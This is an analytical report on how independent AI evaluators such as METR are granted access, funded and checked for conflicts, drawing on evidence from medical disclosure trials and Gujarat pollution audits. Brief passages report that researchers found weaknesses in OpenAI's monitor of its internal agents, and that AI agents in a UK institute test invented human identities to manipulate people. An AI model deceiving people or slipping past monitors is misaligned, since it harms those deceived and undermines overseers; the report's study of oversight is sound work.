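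The terms of METR's work varied a lot during 2026 and did not improve steadily. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and let Anthropic edit its summary of the tests before approving it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block the review entirely.

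| Published in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR reports |
|---|---|---|
| May: study of four developers | Withdraw silently; redact its own non-public information | Minor edits after the companies saw a draft; some supporting details removed |
| 1 September: Mythos 5.1 summary | Review and edit the text | METR signed off on the final version |
| 20 October: review of the misalignment section | Veto publication; redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
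| 5 November: acceleration at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence removed |

Anthropic had a veto over the October review but redacted nothing. In November, when METR controlled its own conclusions, Anthropic redacted a great deal. This is probably because the October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's risk report, while the November team had seen far more confidential information. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of an evaluator's independence, since it also depends on how much the evaluator saw.

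### New terms for evaluators on the inside

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out better terms on 15 October. The company had promised stronger outside assessment in September and had signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic said METR staff would have "employee-like access", named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators, and said it was talking to others.

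Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

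These categories are much narrower than the "any non-public information" that Anthropic could remove from the November assessment, which had begun two months before the announcement. How much difference this makes will depend on how Anthropic interprets the categories. For example, "details of how its models are built" could cover a good part of the information METR needs in order to explain why progress is speeding up.

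Anthropic also says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial conditions if free tokens don't count as payment. An evaluator is less clearly independent operationally when its staff work in the company's office on company laptops.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its inspectors, Anthropic could end the arrangement because its commitment is voluntary.

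OpenAI announced embedded assessments of its own in November. One of the assessors is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, so one of OpenAI's main competitors may own part of its assessor. If Anthropic still has the stake, Goodfire could have a reason to be hard on OpenAI. It could also have a reason to be gentle if it wants OpenAI to invite it back, and the two pressures are unlikely to cancel out exactly.

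METR had already worked inside OpenAI. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this.

### What AEF-1 asks about money and jobs

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR, has written a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the audit of undeclared ties in social media research, reviewed the standard in December in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) and found several gaps.

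| Clause | What it covers | The gap, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The developer had no organisational or financial control over the evaluator | A competitor of the developer could have such control |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest | The checklist can miss relatives, friends and colleagues |
| 2.4(3) | Disclosure of ownership stakes, including a competitor's | The evaluator's donors can hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them |
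| 2.4(5) | Whether staff on the evaluation also work for the developer or a direct competitor | Recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers |

The last gap is the easiest to confirm. The employment question covers only simultaneous employment, so it misses job talks. In its November assessment, METR correctly answered "No" although one of the evaluators had discussed a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks anyway.

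Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 and joined METR. About five months later, he was credited in the *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI and other companies. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his recent job at OpenAI. *PNAS* would have required him to declare it, because its disclosure rule covers the previous four years. But Cunningham left with a complaint about how OpenAI treated research, so any bias could as easily be against the company as for it. Bak-Coleman also names Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its GPT-4o system card, then co-wrote an evaluation of GPT-4o for the research organisation Transluce.

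These cases show a risk of bias that a standard form failed to record, but none shows that anyone changed a finding. Clause 2.4 of AEF-1 covers all relevant conflicts, which would include a job offer. But people tend to answer only the questions on the form, and in Bak-Coleman's audit, authors often left out ties even where a journal's rules required disclosure. Adding questions about the previous four years and any current talks about a job to the form would take evaluators almost no extra effort.

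Disclosure alone would not solve the competitor problem. Goodfire would have to reveal any stake Anthropic still holds, but clause 2.2 would not stop it from assessing OpenAI. For comparison, Bak-Coleman cites the two main American heart associations, which let a panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

### Bias, risk and public trust

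Bak-Coleman objects more broadly to who funds the evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (November 2026), he traces connections between AI companies, billionaires who invest in them, the charities those billionaires fund, and members of the Forum. He argues that many of the members belong to a network that grew on money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good. He asks how people would react if investors in oil companies funded the charities behind a group that evaluated oil companies.

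A map of connections shows that a donor's interests could influence an evaluator, and that the public may trust the evaluator less if they notice, but it can't show that any evaluation is wrong. Bak-Coleman says he is concerned about the perception of independence as well as its reality. He quotes METR's own conflicts policy, where the test is whether full publication of a conflict would leave a reasonable outsider with "materially less trust in the assessment". That is a good test, but METR's staff can't find out how outsiders would react by asking themselves. They could show the same assessment to two groups of readers, tell only one group about the donors, and compare how much each group trusts it.

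The oil comparison also leaves out the direction of any bias. Oil investors would presumably want their evaluators to play down the danger, but many donors to AI safety groups fear the technology, and their money might push evaluators to overstate its dangers.

Bak-Coleman expects some people to reply that billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, but this answers only part of the objection. A donor who gives shares to a charity no longer profits from them personally, but if the charity keeps the shares, its budget rises and falls with the AI company's value. Evaluators that hope for grants from the charity then have an interest in the company's value too.

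SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, had criticized METR's role two months earlier in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic socially, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away.

METR supplied the evidence for the first complaint by disclosing that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. Such ties create a serious risk of bias, greater than the risk from a distant donor, because it is hard to write harshly about a friend's work. They don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

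The complaint about staff is more about competence than bias, because even an honest team will miss things if it is too small. Six people inside Anthropic are better than the equivalent of two and a half, but they still have to cover the company's models, safety practices and incidents.

Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. Since September, Anthropic has given up its veto and METR has criticised the company in public, so the arrangement has worked better than Gyges predicted. But Anthropic could also drop the check on computing power partway through, and METR could only report it.

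The evaluators mainly reply that they disclose their conflicts of interest and refuse the riskiest kind of funding. METR calls the accuracy and impartiality of its assessments its highest priority and promises to disclose any conflict it can't remove. It has largely kept that promise, since its critics take much of their evidence from its own reports. People involved in AEF-1 answered Bak-Coleman's first essay by sending him the standard, which prompted his second. Disclosure helps readers judge the risk, but it doesn't give METR a right to continued access.

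### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers never reach the stage of negotiating over redactions. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) surveyed the Coalition's members, who don't take money from big technology companies. Of the AI researchers who answered, 72% named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. Among the surveyed researchers, 55% said their personal safety was getting worse.

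The survey is good evidence that many independent researchers meet these barriers, but not of how common the barriers are in the whole field. People who join a group that campaigns for access to data are likely to have had trouble getting it, and those with the worst experiences may have been keenest to answer. The Coalition's launch announcement also doesn't give the number of respondents. If there were 60, the margin of error on the 72% would be about 11 points, even if they were a random sample of members.

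The Coalition also reports that funders close to Silicon Valley now dominate as US government grants dwindle, and that they prefer research on distant threats to human survival over research on present harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. If so, philanthropy could bias the overall record much as industrial selection does, even if METR and every other evaluator reported honestly.

### Government institutes

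Governments can fund evaluations without money from developers or donors. Moody (2026) notes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that the UK's AI Security Institute is government-funded. During one of the institute's security tests, AI agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people, and the institute published an incident report. That was awkward for both the institute and Anthropic, whose model was responsible.

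But public money doesn't guarantee access. The UK institute has relied on developers' voluntary cooperation, so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A government that hopes to attract AI companies may also prefer reassuring results. Public and private evaluators aren't fully separate either, because METR receives money from the UK institute and has a contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office.

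The European Union is going further by giving its regulator legal powers. The AI Act mentions access through a model's ordinary programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, the Commission's draft rules specify that this includes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the computers it runs on, and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. An evaluator with that right could ask for the check on computing power again after a company had dropped it, if the law covered the question.

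Mowshowitz has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full version of METR's November report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Lawmakers could read the redacted evidence in private, which would make it less likely to help Anthropic's competitors.

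## Testing the remedies: disclosure, registration and independent money

Most proposals for improving AI evaluation would have researchers disclose their ties, companies register tests in advance, or someone other than the developer pay the evaluator. These remedies are milder than subpoenas and inspection powers, which can force a company to hand over evidence. Medicine, psychology and environmental regulation have already tried disclosure, registration and independent funding, and in a few cases researchers have measured the effects.

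### How readers react to a disclosure

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues published *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, which tested whether doctors trust a trial less when a drug company has paid for it. Each of 269 doctors read three summaries of invented trials of invented drugs. One summary named a large drug company as the funder, one named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and one did not mention funding. The trials' methods also varied from weak to strong. The Incidental Economist describes the design in *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*.

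The doctors recognised weak methods, but they also rated the company's trials lower. The odds of a doctor being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after a company trial as after an NIH trial. If 50% would prescribe a drug after reading the NIH version, about 34% would after reading the same trial with a company's name on it.

Some discount is reasonable, because readers can't tell from a summary whether a company withheld data or whole trials. But as The Incidental Economist points out, it is unclear how large the discount should be. The doctors discounted rigorous company trials about as much as careless ones.

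Other doctors reacted less to disclosure. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists judged a trial of an invented antipsychotic about equally reliable whether or not they learned that a company had funded it. A trial among general practitioners, *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, found no evidence that disclosure had a large effect on their confidence.

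A funding statement adds little to a system card, because readers already know the developer wrote it. It is more useful on a university paper supported by a developer's money or computing credits, which readers might otherwise mistake for an independent evaluation.

### How disclosure affects the person who discloses

Disclosure can also change the advice itself. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with 147 students and jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full results. Some students saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed how much money it held. Others acted as advisers, who examined the jar closely and suggested a value.

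Guessers in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, their advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more if the guess was too high, and guessers in one of those groups received a note saying so.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
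| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure made guessers more sceptical. Their average guess was $6.02 below the average advice, compared with $3.35 when they did not know about the conflict. But the advice had risen by $4, so the extra scepticism did not fully offset the increase.

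The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess with disclosure was almost exactly right, but only because the inflated advice happened to offset students' tendency to underestimate the jars. Individual guesses were still less accurate with disclosure, and guessers earned less, though the fall in earnings narrowly missed the usual 5% significance threshold. Cain acknowledged this weakness and repeated the experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of real houses, which people judged better. Guessers again earned less when they knew about the conflict, as Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency*.

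Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more after disclosure because they expect the listener to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In a follow-up experiment, people judged biased advice to be less unethical when a disclosure came first. A minority of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure became more restrained.

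Disclosure can even make people more likely to follow bad advice. In another experiment, advisers could gain by recommending the worse of two lotteries. Of the people who received that recommendation, 52% followed it when they didn't know about the adviser's interest and 81% when the adviser had disclosed it. People who heard the disclosure trusted the advice less but felt awkward about rejecting it, since that might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could decide in private or learned of the conflict from someone else.

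That awkwardness should matter little to someone reading a benchmark report alone, though it could affect a hospital manager in a meeting with a salesperson. Exaggeration is a more relevant risk for AI, but unlike the anonymous students, a scientist who exaggerates in print risks her reputation. Researchers could easily test whether disclosure leads AI scientists to exaggerate. They could ask scientists to summarise the same company-funded results, tell half of them beforehand that a funding statement would appear above the summary, and compare the wording.

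Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is deliberately lying, whereas a researcher with a grant from a developer usually believes what she writes.

*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) summarises several studies of disclosure outside the laboratory, under US laws that make drug companies publish their payments to doctors. A Massachusetts law reduced prescriptions of antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. The federal law had little effect on average payments, but companies paid larger amounts to fewer doctors. Disclosure could similarly concentrate industry money in AI if researchers with trivial ties dropped them to avoid the paperwork and companies gave more to the rest.

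Even a perfect funding disclosure rule would not reveal unpublished results. A company can include a complete funding statement with every comparison it publishes and still withhold the ones its model lost.

### Fixing the plan before the results

Registration targets the missing results directly. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, supported by one US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, but all 25 published later were. The share of trials that found a significant benefit on their main outcome fell from 57% (17 of 30) to 8% (2 of 25).

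A team that registers a trial must name its main outcome in advance. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, a measure of heart health other than the main outcome improved significantly. If those teams had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the data, about half of the registered trials could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%.

Registration began partway through the period studied, so the comparison can't fully separate its effect from other changes over time. Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials did not use tougher comparisons, since about 60% of trials in both periods tested the treatment against a placebo. But drug developers may have been running out of easy discoveries, and better routine care may have left less room for a new drug to help. Unfavorable results can also come out without registration, as they did in the unregistered trial that showed the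 drugs for irregular heartbeats were deadly.

Companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 registered trials, and nearly all of those still found no benefit. This suggests that company involvement does not always produce a flattering result when the plan is public and a government institute is the main funder.

Psychology journals have gone further with Registered Reports, for which a journal reviews the study plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

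Researchers choose this format themselves, often to repeat an earlier study or test a doubtful idea, so some of the gap reflects the questions they ask. *Preregistration in practice* summarises two other comparisons that also included studies with a registered plan but no promise of publication. These found smaller gaps, 64% against 79% and 48% against 66%. The promise to publish may therefore matter as much as the plan, because a team guaranteed publication has no reason to abandon a paper with a dull result.

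### What registering an AI test would require

To register a test of its model, the hospital-notes company would state the exact version, the hospitals, the number of notes, what counts as a serious error and who will judge that. It would specify the software and computing power the model may use, since these can change a score by 30 points, as they did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. It would also state how many versions it will test and when it will publish the results, whatever they are.

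The main difficulty is that a developer may change a chatbot every week. By the time doctors have checked 500 summaries, customers may be using a different model. The developer could keep a frozen copy available until the report comes out, which would make the test repeatable, but the results would not cover the latest model. It could also register a standing procedure, such as running the same 500 notes through every new release and publishing each score within a week. This approach would suit automatic tests better than trials with doctors or pupils.

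Any result also needs a rule for when it expires. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which a finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change.

Companies may object that a public plan tells competitors what they are about to release. A sealed entry would solve this. The company would deposit a digital fingerprint of the plan, which reveals nothing by itself but lets anyone check later that the plan has not changed. But the registry would have to publish the number of sealed entries, or a company could seal 50 plans and open only the one that worked.

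Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that no registration form can stop companies from trying out study designs in private before they declare one. For example, the hospital-notes company might test its model on ten wards, find error rates between 2% and 8%, and register a trial on the ward with 2%. A new test on that ward would correct for luck in the pilot, but the model would still benefit from being tested on an easy ward. Outsiders would have to choose the wards to prevent this.

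Registration also needs someone to enforce it. Leading medical journals began refusing unregistered trials in 2005, but a company can publish its evaluation results in a blog post without any editor's approval. The owner of a benchmark is better placed to enforce registration, because it can decline to verify a score unless the developer registered the run and reported all earlier attempts.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

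The best evidence on who should pay an evaluator comes from audits of industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

In a two-year experiment, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the auditing system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

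1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could not pick a lenient one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that did not depend on the findings.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and measured the same pollutants again. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

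Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than the firms' character. In response, the factories cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations across all pollutants.

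The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A few back-checks can deter a lot of cheating. If engineers repeat one reading in five, an auditor who fakes ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated.

A benchmark score is even easier to check than a chimney's emissions, because a second team can run the same questions on a frozen copy of the model. But an evaluator's conclusion that a model poses a low risk of catastrophe can't be checked by repeating a measurement. A second team can only review the evidence and see whether it reaches the same judgement. Gujarat's regulator also had legal power over the factories, while most AI evaluators get access only when a company invites them.

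### Who chooses, who pays and who can leave

Moving the money does not guarantee independence if the developer still picks the evaluator or can end the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | The factory could switch auditors |
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central fund | The regulator and researchers |
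| Pooled AI fund (proposed) | The fund | Developers, perhaps with donors | A developer could leave unless a law prevented it |
| Public research computing | A public body selects projects | Mostly taxpayers | The government |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | The government, or a developer that withdraws voluntary access |
| Illinois audits from 2028 | Probably the developer, as in financial audits | Probably the developer | The developer might switch auditors but could not skip the audit |

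The pooled fund that two policy researchers proposed in Tech Policy Press most resembles the Gujarat design. Developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each for the largest companies in 2025. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel.

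The proposal does not include a lottery or back-checks. It calls for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, to organise the first contributions, so the companies would have a say in the fund's design. A voluntary fund with six equal contributors would lose a sixth of its income if one left after a harsh report, a problem that a compulsory levy would solve.

Public computing lets academics run large experiments without asking a developer for computing credit. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme to provide it, though companies donated part of the resources, including $30 million worth from Nvidia and $20 million worth from Microsoft. Testing need not be very expensive. Adamczewski and Bloom's test of five models on Erdős problems had a maximum computing budget of $102,000. But a public computer can only run models that developers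 have released for download, so testing a closed model still means using its developer's service.

Government institutes have skilled staff and, in Britain, early access to some models, but ministers set their priorities and can limit what the institutes study without changing their findings. When the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

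A 2026 Illinois law is the first in a US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Developers will not be able to drop the audits, but if they hire their own auditors, the law will leave in place the incentive that corrupted the reports from Gujarat's old audits, which were also compulsory.

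The state could reduce that risk by assigning auditors at random from an approved list and paying for back-checks. It could also stop auditors from selling other services to the same developer. Arthur Andersen, which failed to expose false accounts at the energy company Enron, had earned millions in consulting fees from Enron.

### OpenAI's grants for research on teenagers

A company can also pay outsiders directly and promise them independence. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* offered $5 million for studies of how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, with up to $1 million per project. Applicants must disclose conflicts of interest. Projects are judged partly on whether they can produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favour AI companies.

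The other terms give OpenAI considerable influence. A panel of "internal experts and advisors" chooses the winners, partly by how well a project complements OpenAI's own research agenda. Every team must send OpenAI a final report. OpenAI encourages researchers to publish but does not make it a condition of funding. Nothing in the announcement stops them from publishing, but a team with an awkward result could report it only to OpenAI. A separate grant agreement will set the remaining terms.

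The timetable could also affect which studies get funded. OpenAI promised decisions by 13 November 2026 and wants a progress update, with early findings "where appropriate", in the first quarter of 2027. That gives teams at most four and a half months, and they may need to get ethical approval and parents' consent in that time. A survey can meet that schedule more easily than a study that follows teenagers for years, but the longer study is more likely to detect slow harms. Choosing quick methods for practical reasons could therefore bias the evidence much as industrial selection does.

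OpenAI's earlier programme, *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025), offered up to $2 million and drew more than 1,000 applications. If the average grant was $50,000, OpenAI could fund about 40 of them, or 4%. Its choice of applicants could shape the findings a great deal, even if it had no further contact with them.

*Beware of OpenAI's 'Grantwashing' on AI Harms* (Matias and Epps, 2025) criticised that programme for offering $5,000 to $100,000 per project when the median grant from the US National Institute of Mental Health was $642,918. It argued that small studies "inevitably" give inconclusive results. That goes too far, because a few dozen good interviews can reveal a problem nobody had thought to measure. The new programme's $1 million limit largely resolves the complaint about size, although only five projects could receive that much.

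Their complaint about data still applies. OpenAI has records of how people use ChatGPT, but the announcement of the teen programme includes no offer to give researchers access to them. Matias and Epps also report that grieving families who blame technology companies have refused to talk to scientists who take those companies' money. A grant of any size can therefore prevent researchers from getting evidence they need.

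One proposal is for AI companies to spend 3% to 5% of their research budgets on independent safety science, as the Human Genome Project did to study the ethical and social effects of genetics. OpenAI could improve its grant programme for much less money. It could let an outside panel choose the projects, require every team to publish within a year of finishing, and provide privacy-protected usage data with each grant.

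### Assurance levels and protected access

Audits differ so much in depth that a reader needs to know what kind took place. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 was the best practice when they wrote in January 2026. Auditors at this level rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Level 2 requires more confidential information and covers the company as a whole. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and accept that levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

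Such a scale would stop a developer from presenting a week of testing as equivalent to a full inspection. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain business if the proposal were adopted. That is a reason to have someone else accredit the auditors, as the proposal itself recommends.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort evaluators' access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators send questions to the model and read its answers. At the middle level they also see some of its internal calculations, and at the highest they can inspect all of them and retrain the model. Time also limits what evaluators can find, and Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. If evaluators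 find nothing dangerous after a few days of only asking questions, that is weak evidence that the model has no dangerous capabilities.

Researchers without an agreement may lose their accounts or be sued for testing whether a chatbot will give dangerous instructions, because such tests can break the developer's terms of use. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies promise not to punish good-faith research. Brundage and colleagues support a similar protection for people who follow accepted practices. This protection would place little burden on developers, but they would need a way to tell researchers from criminals who claim to be researchers. An independent body could vet applicants, so that a company could not exclude its critics.

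### What independence costs

Developers have a legitimate security concern. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with access to a model's internal probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and those who visit several companies could unintentionally carry knowledge between them. Temporary accounts and secure rooms reduce the danger but take staff time. Random assignment makes the concern worse because a developer would have to show its secrets to evaluators it did not choose, and it may refuse if access is voluntary.

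Few people are also qualified to do the work. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. One such study a year at each of five developers would need about three staff-years, which seems manageable. Studying six major releases a year at each would need about 18 staff-years, and back-checks would need more people who had not worked on the original study. Developers would want to hire those people. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for anyone who moves between a developer and an auditor, but a long one would leave even fewer experts available.

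Replacing company money also gives more influence to governments and philanthropists, who have their own biases. Using several funders helps only if their biases run in different directions. If four funders' biases are independent and each typically shifts a result by 10 points, the average of their four studies will typically be off by about 5, but if all four share a 10-point bias, the average will still be off by 10.
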